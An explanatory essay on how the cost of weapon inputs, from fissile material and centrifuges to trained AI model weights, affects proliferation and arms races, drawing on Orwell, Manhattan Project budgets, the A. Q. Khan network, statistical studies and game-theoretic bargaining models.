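# How the cost of weapon inputs shapes arms races and proliferation, from fissile material to trained AI models

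## Input cost, copying cost and the spread of weapons

The cost of a weapon's inputs, such as materials, equipment, computing power, data and skilled people, helps determine who can have the weapon and how many each owner can build. Nine states possess about 12,000 nuclear weapons, according to *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment*. There are about 100 million Kalashnikov-type rifles, and Prospect Journal's *How Much for a Kalashnikov?* (2011) attributes nine in ten of them to unlicensed local makers.

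Cost does not explain all of that difference. Some states that could afford a bomb have never built one, and treaties and alliances account for much of their restraint. But cost explains enough that strategists and economists have built models that link the price of inputs to the number of possessors, the pace of arming and the risk of preventive war (an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later). Researchers have since applied this reasoning to military AI, where the main inputs are computing power and trained models. It fits AI imperfectly because a trained model is a computer file that is very expensive to produce but almost free to copy.

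### Orwell's rule

The best-known statement of the idea is George Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), published about ten weeks after Hiroshima. Orwell complained that the newspapers had printed plenty of diagrams of protons and neutrons but had neglected the practical question of how hard the bomb was to make. He argued that, with some exceptions, an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, whereas "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He put tanks, battleships and bombing planes in the first group, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades in the second.

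In Orwell's account, almost any country could produce the flintlock musket, and its simplicity made the American and French revolutions possible. The later breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could still manufacture it and smugglers could easily move it, so Boers, Bulgars, Abyssinians, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence, sometimes with success. He argued that every subsequent advance favoured the industrial state, and he counted five states able to wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and three in 1945.

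The bomb could have reversed this. Orwell recalled that before August 1945, many people believed splitting the atom was purely a problem for physicists, and that once they solved it, almost anybody could have the weapon. President Truman's remarks suggested instead that the bomb required an industrial effort that perhaps three or four countries could manage. Orwell therefore expected two or three super-states, each with the bomb, that would tacitly agree not to use it on one another and continue to rule everybody else.

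Orwell repeated the general opinion that the Soviet Union would have the bomb within a few years, and it tested one in 1949. His guess about how many states would have the bomb was less accurate. Nine now do, including Pakistan and North Korea, neither of which is an industrial giant. The Los Angeles Times, in *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013), noted that he never asked what happens when a super-state collapses. His claim about despotism is much harder to test than his claim about numbers, and a reader can accept either without the other.

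Orwell wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", but he did not explore how a cheap defence would affect his rule. If the atomic bomb had been as easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock, he thought, it might have caused a return to barbarism, or it might instead have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state. He considered only manufacture, so his rule does not cover a weapon that is expensive to invent but free to copy.

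### Four costs

"Expensive or difficult to make" can refer to several different costs. The *development cost* is what the first possessor pays to obtain the first usable weapon. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945) put the price of the bomb, together with the last nine days of the war, at $2 billion. The *copying cost* is what another actor pays to duplicate an existing weapon or a component of one. The *entry cost* is everything a given actor must pay to become a possessor, whether it develops or copies. This cost differs between actors, since a state with its own reactors and physicists starts much closer to a bomb than a state without them. The *unit cost*, which economists call marginal cost, is what a possessor pays for one more usable weapon.

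A simple example shows why these distinctions matter. Let D be the development cost, E the entry cost of a later possessor and c the unit cost, assumed constant for simplicity. The first possessor spends D + (n − 1)c to acquire n weapons, and a later one spends E + (n − 1)c. If D is 1,000 and c is 10, the first weapon costs 1,000, but a hundred cost 1,990, or about 20 each. If c is close to zero, a hundred cost barely more than the first. And if E is only 5, the first possessor's high development cost does not keep others from acquiring the weapon.

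### A high price and a refusal to sell

A buyer with enough money can afford an expensive input but may still be unable to get a scarce one. When an input has few suppliers and no good substitute (a chokepoint), those suppliers may refuse to sell to a particular buyer at any price.

Libya under Muammar Qadhafi is the standard example. It had oil revenue and, by many accounts, wanted a nuclear bomb from soon after the 1969 coup. NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview* records a long series of failed purchases. Libya reportedly tried to buy finished weapons from China in 1970 and allegedly tried India in 1978. In 1973 the French government blocked a sale of twenty calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with magnets, and France later cancelled a 600-megawatt reactor after other governments objected. In 1982 Libya failed to buy a uranium-processing plant from a Belgian firm. Over the same decades it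 did make poison gas. The Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons* reports a 1992 CIA estimate of as much as 100 tons of chemical agents. The government and its money were the same in both cases, so much of the difference probably came from the inputs and who controlled them.

Scarcity of this kind lasts only as long as every supplier refuses to sell. In 1997 A. Q. Khan, the chief architect of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, began to supply Libya with centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. He sent twenty complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and a few years later he added the blueprint of a bomb. One willing seller had made some of the scarce inputs available for money, but Libya lacked the skilled people to use them. It told inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had nobody competent to evaluate the blueprint,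 and it had built no industrial-scale plant when American and British ships intercepted a cargo of centrifuge parts in October 2003. Qadhafi renounced the programme that December without having obtained a bomb.

Barriers also affect cheap weapons, but mostly by changing their price. Killicoat's World Bank working paper *Weaponomics* assembled Kalashnikov prices across countries and years, and found that measures of the difficulty of illicit trade were consistently significant in explaining why prices vary.

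### Rival and non-rival goods

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it precludes another's. Uranium is rival, because a kilogram in one bomb cannot be in another, while a file is non-rival, because it can be in any number of places at once. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of economic growth on this distinction, treating rivalry as purely a property of the technology. In his account, designs are non-rival, since a photocopier or a disk drive reproduces them for a trivial fraction of what they cost to create. Skills are rival, because a person can be in only one place and training a second person costs as much as training the first.

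Romer expressed the consequence for production as F(A, kX) = kF(A, X), where F is output, A the non-rival inputs and X the rival ones. Multiplying the rival inputs by k multiplies output by k, with no change in A. In his example, a firm makes 100,000 disk drives a year with one factory and a hundred workers. It can double its output by adding a second factory and another hundred workers, using the same design. Similarly, making twice as many bombs of one type takes twice as much fissile material (highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which sustains the chain reaction) but no new design.

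The Libyan case involved both kinds of good. American analysts believe that the blueprint went from China to Pakistan and from Pakistan to Libya, and each supplier could share it and still keep it. The centrifuges had to travel by sea, where a navy could stop them.

Excludability, an owner's ability to keep others from using a good, is separate from rivalry and depends on law as well as technology. Encryption and copyright can make a computer program excludable even though it is non-rival, but they protect it less well than a locked warehouse protects physical goods. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. They distinguish AI chips, which are physical objects that can serve only one user at a time, from data, algorithms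 and trained models, which are easy to share and hard to recall after publication.

A trained AI model falls on the file side of that line because it is stored as a file of numbers. Modern AI models are networks of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. In *training*, developers run vast quantities of data through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The final weights are then saved in a file. In *inference*, which means running the finished model, a computer combines a new input with the stored weights to calculate an answer. A single inference takes far less computing power than a training run, and anyone with the file and suitable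 hardware can perform it.

### Six weapons compared

Rifles are far easier to copy than stealth aircraft. The basic design of the Kalashnikov has not changed since 1947, according to Small Arms Survey's *The Economics of Small Arms* (2007). Anyone copying it therefore doesn't have to keep up with a changing design. In one Kenyan town, the price of a Kalashnikov fell from fifteen cows in 1986 to four in 2005, according to Prospect Journal.

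Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons such as aircraft have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Imperial Germany managed to build a match for the British battleship Dreadnought, but a century later China struggled to bring its jet fighters up to the American standard. Much of the expense comes late in the work. Engineers on the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, estimated that the last 10 percent of the job took 40 percent of the cost, according to an analysis in The Washington Post. China has still invested heavily in stealth. A US Air Force study, covered by Military Times in *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), concludes that China has put too much weight on the technology and too little on how the aircraft work with the rest of an air force. The Air Force is not a neutral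 judge of its main rival, but if it is right, China could copy an American aircraft perfectly and still not match what the US can do with it.

The ratings below are relative to the other weapons in the table.

| Weapon | Development cost | Copying cost | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | High: the first one took a huge industrial effort | High: a blueprint does not supply the fissile material | High: each warhead needs fissile material of its own |
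| Assault rifle | Low: a simple mechanical design | Low: unlicensed workshops can make it | Low: common materials and ordinary machine tools |
| Stealth aircraft | High: the final stages consume much of the budget | High: plans do not convey manufacturing skill | High: engine parts allow almost no deviation |
| Malware | Low for common kinds: a programmer and a computer suffice | Low: it is a file | Low: one more copy uses no new material |
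| Trained AI model | High: a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars | Low: the weights are a file | Low: another running copy needs chips and power but no new training |
| Small autonomous drone | Low: hobby parts and narrow software | Low: the same parts are on general sale | Low: a small airframe and consumer electronics |

Some entries need qualifying. The malware ratings are based on Romer's reasoning about software, not on market prices, and a tool for breaking into one well-guarded network can cost far more to develop than a common virus. A nuclear warhead costs much more than a rifle but much less than the programme that produced the first warhead. The drone's low ratings agree with a 2015 open letter from AI researchers, who warned that autonomous weapons would need no costly or scarce raw materials.

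The trained model is the only entry that combines a high development cost with low costs everywhere else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of training a leading system from scratch at more than $100 million. Others may pay nothing for the weights, since some developers publish them for anyone to download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that such models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months.

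### Two kinds of proliferation, and arms races

Proliferation can mean that new actors acquire a weapon (*horizontal* proliferation) or that existing possessors enlarge their arsenals (*vertical* proliferation). Entry cost mainly affects the horizontal kind and unit cost the vertical kind, so a weapon can spread quickly in one sense and slowly in the other, as nuclear weapons did. Caughley (2025), in *Racing Towards Risk*, puts the peak of the American arsenal at 31,000 weapons in 1967 and that of the Soviet arsenal at an estimated 40,000 in 1986, when only a handful of other states had any. Since then, the world total has fallen to less than a third of the Soviet peak alone, while Pakistan and North Korea have tested their first bombs. Vertical proliferation has little meaning for software, because an actor that holds one copy can have as many as its hardware will run.

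An arms race is a competitive build-up of military capability between hostile states. Caughley notes that nuclear arms races have no common definition, and he counts warheads as well as the missiles, submarines, aircraft and skills needed to deliver them. Recognising a race is harder than defining one because governments are secretive and routine modernisation of an old arsenal can look like an attempt to get ahead.

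According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses. They also agree that this competition could include an arms race in military applications.

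## Fissile material as the limiting input of nuclear weapons

The United States spent most of its wartime bomb budget on producing fissile material and very little on designing weapons. Schwartz's *The Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, at about $21.6 billion through 1945 in 1990s prices, or roughly $2 billion at the time. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 63 percent of it, and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, took another 21 percent. The remaining 16 percent covered everything else, including the Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed and assembled the bombs. *Atomic Audit*, the 1998 book on which Schwartz's summary draws, puts Los Alamos at about 4 percent of the total.

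Fissile material is expensive because it does not occur naturally in a form that weapons can use. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and it is chemically almost identical to the rest. Raising that share (enrichment) required enormous plants in the 1940s. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from the used fuel (reprocessing). Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call the production of fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon.

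On these figures, a free and perfect bomb design would have saved the United States about 4 percent of what it spent on the bomb. Knowing which enrichment method worked best was worth more. Oak Ridge ran three methods during the war because nobody knew this in advance, and a later programme with that knowledge could skip the other two. Information can therefore lower the entry cost of a nuclear weapon by more than design's share of the cost, but the later programme still has to build a plant.

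### The bill for an arsenal

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, counts fissile material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The unit defines how large a discrepancy in a plant's accounts inspectors must be able to detect, and it is tiny compared with the tonnes of material that a large civilian fuel industry handles each year.

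Once the plants exist, another bomb costs far less than the first. Schwartz counts more than 70,000 American warheads built between 1945 and 1990, for which the country produced 745 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 103.5 tonnes of plutonium. Developing, testing and building the warheads cost $409 billion, or a little under $6 million each. This was 7 percent of the $5.8 trillion that Schwartz attributes to the whole nuclear weapons programme up to 1996, including the future cost of cleaning up after it. Bombers, missiles, submarines and other means of delivery accounted for 56 percent, whereas material had been the main cost of the first bomb.

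The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency with its own budget, paid nearly the whole cost of the armed services' nuclear warheads, so an officer who asked for a nuclear warhead instead of a conventional one got it free. Schwartz reports that former officials thought the stockpile would have been significantly smaller if the services had paid from the beginning. A high unit cost restrains a buyer only if the buyer has to pay it, and a government can set the buyer's price at zero.

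Pakistan's spending is a better guide than the American total to what a small arsenal costs, although Pakistan publishes no nuclear budget. Asim Bashir Khan's *The Price of Nonconventional Security* (2016) adds up the spending he could trace for 2014–15: $600 million for the atomic energy commission, the nuclear regulator and the space agency, $172 million for nuclear-related imports, and $381 million for about 120,000 staff. It gives the total as $1.1 billion, which was 2.6 percent of federal spending and enough to buy 73 fighter jets. This total includes civilian nuclear power, so it probably overstates the cost of the weapons, but it leaves out damage to health and the environment. Other estimates for nearby years range from $781 million to $2.5 billion.

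Dozens of governments could afford even the highest of these figures. Pakistan ranked 146th of 185 countries on the Human Development Index at the time. The running cost of a small arsenal therefore cannot explain why so few states have one. The more likely reasons are that fissile material is hard to get and that few states want the weapon enough to try.

### Buying up the ore

If material is the obstacle, owning the source might be the simplest way to keep it from a rival. The United States and Britain tried this in June 1944, when they created the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium around the world. Its chairman was General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), Groves also ran a secret survey whose staff searched tens of thousands of documents and compiled information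 on more than fifty countries. The Trust bought mineral rights, and in 1945 it persuaded the Belgian government to grant it the entire output of Shinkolobwe, a mine in the Congo. The Manhattan Project paid the money into Groves's personal bank account to avoid questions from Congress.

The scheme was cheap compared with the Manhattan Project as a whole. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program* puts the deposits at $37.5 million between 1944 and 1947, less than 2 percent of what the project had cost by the end of the war. The Trust seemed to have gained a near-monopoly. Groves wrote to Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, in December 1945 that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97 percent of the output of the countries then producing uranium.

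The rest of Groves's letter was less reassuring. The British Empire had 60 percent of the large, lower-grade deposits that companies could soon develop, and Sweden had the other 40 percent. The Trust's nations had only 35 percent of the low-grade deposits that a government, if it disregarded cost, might develop ten or more years later. The Soviet Union and Argentina had the rest. Groves told his superiors that complete control of the world's uranium was impossible. He took comfort in the poor quality of Soviet ore, which he thought would stay in the ground unless "costs of production are completely disregarded".

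Stalin did disregard them. He knew something of the Trust's work through Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent at the British embassy in Washington, and he sent geologists across the Soviet Union to look for uranium. Most of the early ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while Soviet deposits needed roads, buildings and heavy investment before anyone could mine them. By 1948, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the mines were yielding enough for industrial-scale enrichment. The first Soviet test in 1949 shocked Groves, who a year earlier had told the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and skill to come close to duplicating the American effort.

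The Trust had cornered only the cheap uranium. A monopoly of cheap supplies raises a rival's cost of entry, which will stop a rival that is sensitive to cost. It does little to stop a government that has decided to have the weapon at any price, especially when ore is a small part of the total cost. Demand also brings out new supply. The museum's *Grand Junction, CO* credits the Colorado Plateau with 14 percent of the Manhattan Project's uranium, and mills there turned places such as Moab, Utah, into "yellowcake towns", named after the refined ore.

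### From mines to plants

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published by the US State Department in March 1946, a few months after Groves's letter, proposed to solve the problem by putting the monopoly under international control. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, headed the committee behind the report. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the committee's technical advisers, of whom J. Robert Oppenheimer was the most influential.

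The report began its case with the scarcity of raw materials. Uranium was the only natural substance that could maintain a chain reaction, and the report reasoned that protecting the world against the misuse of atomic energy would be vastly more difficult if somebody could get it from clay or iron. Thorium, which was somewhat more abundant, could also yield explosive material, but only through a process that started with a fair amount of uranium. Both elements were widespread, and the committee expected prospectors to find many more sources, but geologists believed that rich concentrations formed only under very special conditions. The areas that an authority would have to survey and control therefore seemed limited.

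According to the State Department's report, the committee wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. The authority would also carry out all dangerous operations, while governments and companies could get licences for the safe ones, as a commentary on the report explained. International ownership would make inspection simpler, because any national uranium mine would be a violation and inspectors would not have to work out what its ore was for. It would also address the risk of competition for rich ore, which the report warned was found in so few places, compared with oil, that competition for it could produce intolerable tension between nations.

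The plan never took effect. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The plan also wrongly assumed that large uranium deposits were rare. Over the next two decades, prospectors found them on several continents, and uranium became an ordinary traded commodity.

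Control then shifted from ore to enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that turn it into bomb material, because there were too many mines to watch. Enrichment and reprocessing plants were few, large and hard to hide. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections (safeguards) of their civilian plants. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts the sale of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

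*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog 2025) explains that inspectors concentrate on material because enrichment and reprocessing produce detectable emissions or need large buildings, while the final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory and be hard to see from outside. Inspectors install cameras and seals, visit declared sites and check operating records. IAEA standards aim for roughly a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion. However, a state could evade this system by building a plant and not declaring it. Iraq did so, and the discovery of its programme in 1991 led to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that sign it.

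### What the centrifuge changed

Controls on enrichment plants work best when the plants are large. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, who writes that early American enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Kemp contrasts this with the gas centrifuge, the spinning machine that Libya bought. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

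Oak Ridge's share of the Manhattan Project cost about $13.6 billion in 1990s prices, nearly 700 times Kemp's $20 million. The comparison overstates the centrifuge's cost advantage, because Oak Ridge had to invent its methods under wartime pressure and soon had a far larger capacity than one bomb a year. Kemp's figure also covers only a working plant, whereas Pakistan had to pay for its engineers to learn, for machines that broke and for much else. One estimate in Asim Khan's survey puts Pakistan's whole programme at $12 billion between 1978 and 1989, including $5 billion for hardware, although Khan notes that the estimate's author does not explain how he reached it. The true cost for a newcomer must lie somewhere between these numbers, and it depends heavily on the newcomer's competence.

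The centrifuge made enrichment cheaper and easier to hide. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that developing countries have the technical ability to build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s, and that its properties make a secret programme enormously difficult to detect. The centrifuge therefore lowered the price that keeps out poor states and reduced the risk of sanctions or attack that a large, visible plant creates for rich ones.

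A. Q. Khan's network then made centrifuges easier to copy. Khan had worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm that served a European centrifuge consortium, and he returned to Pakistan with designs and the names of suppliers. Wood and colleagues trace the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The network sold drawings, finished machines, components and introductions to the companies that made them. It agreed to supply Libya with a plant of about 10,000 centrifuges, to be manufactured across several countries. In 2003 American and British intelligence traced a shipment of parts for Libya from a factory in Malaysia, and German and Italian authorities helped divert the ship to Taranto, Italy.

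A customer with good engineers needed mainly the designs. Libya needed everything, and it still failed.

Kemp doubts that a ban on such sales could have made much difference in the long run. MIT News' *3 Questions* reports that he studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In his account, technology was a real barrier at first, but that barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. He counts 14 countries that acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources" (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation*, 2014). His explanation is that the technology a bomb requires has not changed in half a century, while the general industrial ability of states has kept rising. Export controls on older precision tools lose their value once ordinary machine shops have better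 ones.

He concludes that governments should work on motives, by reducing the threats that make a state want a bomb and by strengthening the stigma attached to having one, as has happened with chemical weapons. He points out that Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never built weapons. Most states with the capability have not built a bomb, because they would have lost valuable ties with countries that oppose proliferation.

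Kemp's history is convincing on capability, but it doesn't show that supply controls are useless. Controls can delay a programme and force it to buy through smugglers, whom intelligence services can watch. Kemp accepts that technology barriers add to the difficulties of a state whose own institutions already hold it back. Concealment has also not been easy for every state. Iran's secret enrichment plant came to light in 2002, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But North Korea surprised a group of visiting Americans in 2010 by showing them a finished centrifuge hall.

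The number of nuclear states is the best evidence that the falling cost of acquiring nuclear weapons has mattered less than people feared. President Kennedy said in 1963 that he was haunted by the thought of ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are still fewer than ten, which the Washington Examiner's *We are closer to nuclear war than at any time since 1962* credits largely to American efforts to deter enemies and reassure allies. Enrichment became dramatically cheaper over the period when Kennedy expected the number to climb, yet the number barely changed. The price of material therefore cannot have been what stopped many of the states that could build a bomb.

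### What the statistics find

Political scientists have tried to separate means from motives by comparing states that sought the bomb with states that did not. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) covered 154 countries from 1945 to 2000. It divided the path to a weapon into three stages (exploring the idea, pursuing it seriously and acquiring a bomb) and used hazard models, which estimate how a country's circumstances change its chance of entering a stage in a given year. Economic development was associated with a higher chance among poorer countries, but the effect weakened and then reversed as countries became rich. External threats also raised the chance, while a great power's protection and close ties to the world economy were associated with a lower one.

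In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Jo and Gartzke (2007) treated starting a weapons programme and possessing a weapon as separate outcomes. They scored each state on a seven-part index of the materials, skills and industries that a bomb requires. This score helped predict which states started programmes, as did threats to their security. Possession depended more on economic capacity, along with security and domestic politics. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a programme, but Jo and Gartzke found no sign that the treaty had slowed proliferation worldwide.

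Both patterns fit a threshold better than the idea that a lower price steadily produces more buyers. A state below a certain level of wealth and industry can't seriously try to build nuclear weapons, but above that level, further wealth does little to predict whether it will. Pakistan, which built them, was not far above the threshold when it began, while Sweden and Japan, which did not, are far above it.

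Outside help can enable a state to acquire nuclear weapons, but studies disagree about which kinds of help do so. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive assistance", meaning help with weapon design, supplies of weapon-grade material, or help building enrichment and reprocessing plants. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that peaceful assistance also made a weapons programme more likely, particularly in states that faced a security threat. Kroenig's evidence implies that suppliers can sell reactors fairly freely as long as they withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology. Fuhrmann's implies that ordinary reactors and training also lower the cost of starting a weapons programme, since they give a country nuclear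 engineers. In both studies, some of the apparent effect of assistance may arise because governments that already want a bomb are more likely to seek nuclear help.

All of these estimates also rest on very few events, because only ten states have ever built a nuclear weapon, including South Africa, which dismantled its six. With so few cases, dating the start of one programme differently can noticeably shift a study's result. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell, 2016) retested the published correlates with methods designed to expose fragile findings and found that these correlates explained the pattern of proliferation poorly. The estimates are therefore more reliable for the direction of these effects than for their size.

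Jacques Hymans thinks the debate overrates resources. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) and a related article in *Foreign Affairs*, he observed that successful programmes launched before 1970 took about seven years, while successful ones launched later took about seventeen, and most of the later attempts failed. Equipment and knowledge spread steadily over those decades, so if they were the main requirements for a bomb, later programmes should have been faster and more successful. Hymans blames management. Many of the later attempts were made under rulers who interfered with their scientists, set impossible deadlines and promoted people for loyalty, which he thinks ruined the professional culture that such a project needs.

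Libya fits this account well, as it had money, machines and a blueprint, but nobody able to judge the equipment or the design. Kemp also regards running a research programme as the hard part that remains, and MIT News quotes him naming Libya and possibly Iraq as states held back by their own institutions. But outside pressure may also explain the slowdown. Programmes that began after 1970 faced inspections, export controls and, in Iraq's case, an Israeli air raid on its reactor, all of which slow even well-managed programmes. Hymans's comparison cannot fully separate these effects from those of poor management. In either case, skilled people and a working organisation are inputs too, and they are harder to buy than centrifuges.

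### AI and the price of expertise

A sufficiently good AI model might supply some of the expertise that a state lacks. Allison and Herzog model what would follow as a race between technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others detect it. They present their model as a way to organise thinking and say that it is not a prediction.

The model gives the would-be proliferator a capability score P and the detectors a score D. P starts at 20 and D at 50, since the authors judge that detection has a comfortable lead today. What matters is the gap A = P − D. The proliferator's score follows an S-shaped curve,

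P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt)),

where t is time in years and g is the speed at which AI and related tools improve. The curve rises quickly at first and then flattens towards 120. This ceiling is how material enters the model. Allison and Herzog argue that AI can compress design work, but that physics and the throughput of material impose limits which no design aid removes. Detection improves in occasional jumps, as it did after the discovery of Iraq's programme, by 5 points in year three and 4 points in year seven.

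The gap then determines the chance q that outsiders discover a secret programme:

q = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4A)).

Discovery is almost certain when the detectors are 30 points ahead. The chance of discovery is 55 percent when the two sides are level, and it never drops below 10 percent, however far ahead the proliferator is. The assumed rate of secret attempts is 0.05 a year worldwide, or one every twenty years, because about ten advanced states are assumed to know how to produce fissile material and each is given a 0.5 percent chance of trying in any year. The expected number of undetected attempts over ten years, R, is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance of escaping discovery, summed over those years. The probability of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R).

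The analysis covers three speeds of AI progress. In the slowest, capability initially doubles about every three years, and the proliferator overtakes the detectors a little after year six. The fastest uses a seven-month doubling time, which observers in 2025 reported for some AI abilities. For each speed, the analysis also tests a crash programme to improve detection, and a version in which more states try to proliferate once they see that they would probably avoid detection.

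| Speed of AI progress | Basic case | Better detection | More states tempted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (doubling in 36 months) | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Medium (25 months) | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Fast (7 months) | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The percentages are the probability of at least one undetected attempt in ten years. Better detection almost eliminates this risk if AI progress is slow but barely reduces it if progress is fast. Allison and Herzog argue that if progress is fast, governments would gain more from export controls, limits on access to model weights, and efforts to reduce the demand for nuclear weapons.

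The most alarming number in the table, 76 percent, depends more on politics than on technology. With 0.05 attempts a year and a 10 percent minimum chance of discovery, R cannot exceed 0.45 in a decade, whatever AI can do. The fast case already reaches 0.40. The jump to 76 percent comes from letting the rate of attempts rise as much as fourfold, a multiplier chosen because it seemed plausible and not because any past case supports it. In the sensitivity tests, raising that multiplier from its low to its high setting more than doubles the risk.

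The treatment of material also rather favours the proliferator. A ceiling of 120 is about twice the level that detection reaches without the crash programme, so in the fast case the ceiling takes effect only after the race is lost. P measures the ability to avoid discovery, so the model does not calculate the cost of the bomb. A real material floor would be the minimum equipment, time and uranium that a state has to obtain even if expert advice is free. Manhattan Project spending suggests that this minimum makes up most of the cost.

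How much AI lowers the cost of acquiring a nuclear weapon therefore depends on whether it helps with producing material as well as with design. Allison and Herzog think it may, by guiding decisions about enrichment and reprocessing and by making it easier to manufacture parts that export controls now restrict. They note that Montgomery (2025) is more sceptical and expects states to have trouble absorbing new technology into their nuclear programmes, as many did with older kinds. They reply that commercial AI is so common that governments will already employ people who know how to use it, much as hobbyists became the core of Ukraine's military drone force. The analogy is limited because the hobbyists already had drones. A Libyan official with a capable model in 2001 might have learned whether the blueprint was any good, but would still have needed a working enrichment plant to use it.

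## How the price of a weapon enters the decision to build it

Enriching uranium became far cheaper after the 1960s, yet few states built a bomb, so a government's decision must depend on more than whether it can afford one. It also depends on how the government expects its rivals to respond. They may attack before the weapon is ready, offer something in return for restraint, or accept a stronger neighbour and concede more to it afterwards. Game theorists study these choices with the bargaining model of war. Several have added a weapon and its price to the model, and they reach different conclusions about whether a cheaper weapon makes war more likely.

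### Why states fight at all

Two states, A and B, divide a stake that is worth 1 in every period. The stake might be territory, oil revenue or influence over a third country. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner keeps the whole stake from then on. Whoever wins, A loses cA per period to the destruction, and B loses cB. War is therefore worth p − cA per period to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

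With p = 0.5 and each side losing 0.05 by fighting, each expects 0.45 from war. Both would prefer any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55, and some such range always exists because war destroys value. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) builds on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 explanation of why states fight anyway. If B expects to become stronger, it will demand a larger share later, and it cannot make a binding promise now not to. A may then choose to fight before its odds get worse. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

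Each period of delay reduces the value of a payoff, multiplying it by a discount factor δ that is less than 1. If δ is 0.9, a share of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10, today.

### When the price is enough to deter

Earlier versions of the model treated B's growing strength as outside its control. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a government chooses to make and has to pay for.

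Let k be the price of the weapon to B, which is its entry cost. Let w(0) be what B would get from war without the weapon, and w(1) what it would get with it. In the simplest version there are two periods, and B pays k in the first to have the weapon in the second. It does not arm if

δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k.

The left side is B's gain from the weapon, discounted because it arrives one period late. If this discounted gain is no larger than the price, B stays unarmed and A does not need to threaten or pay B.

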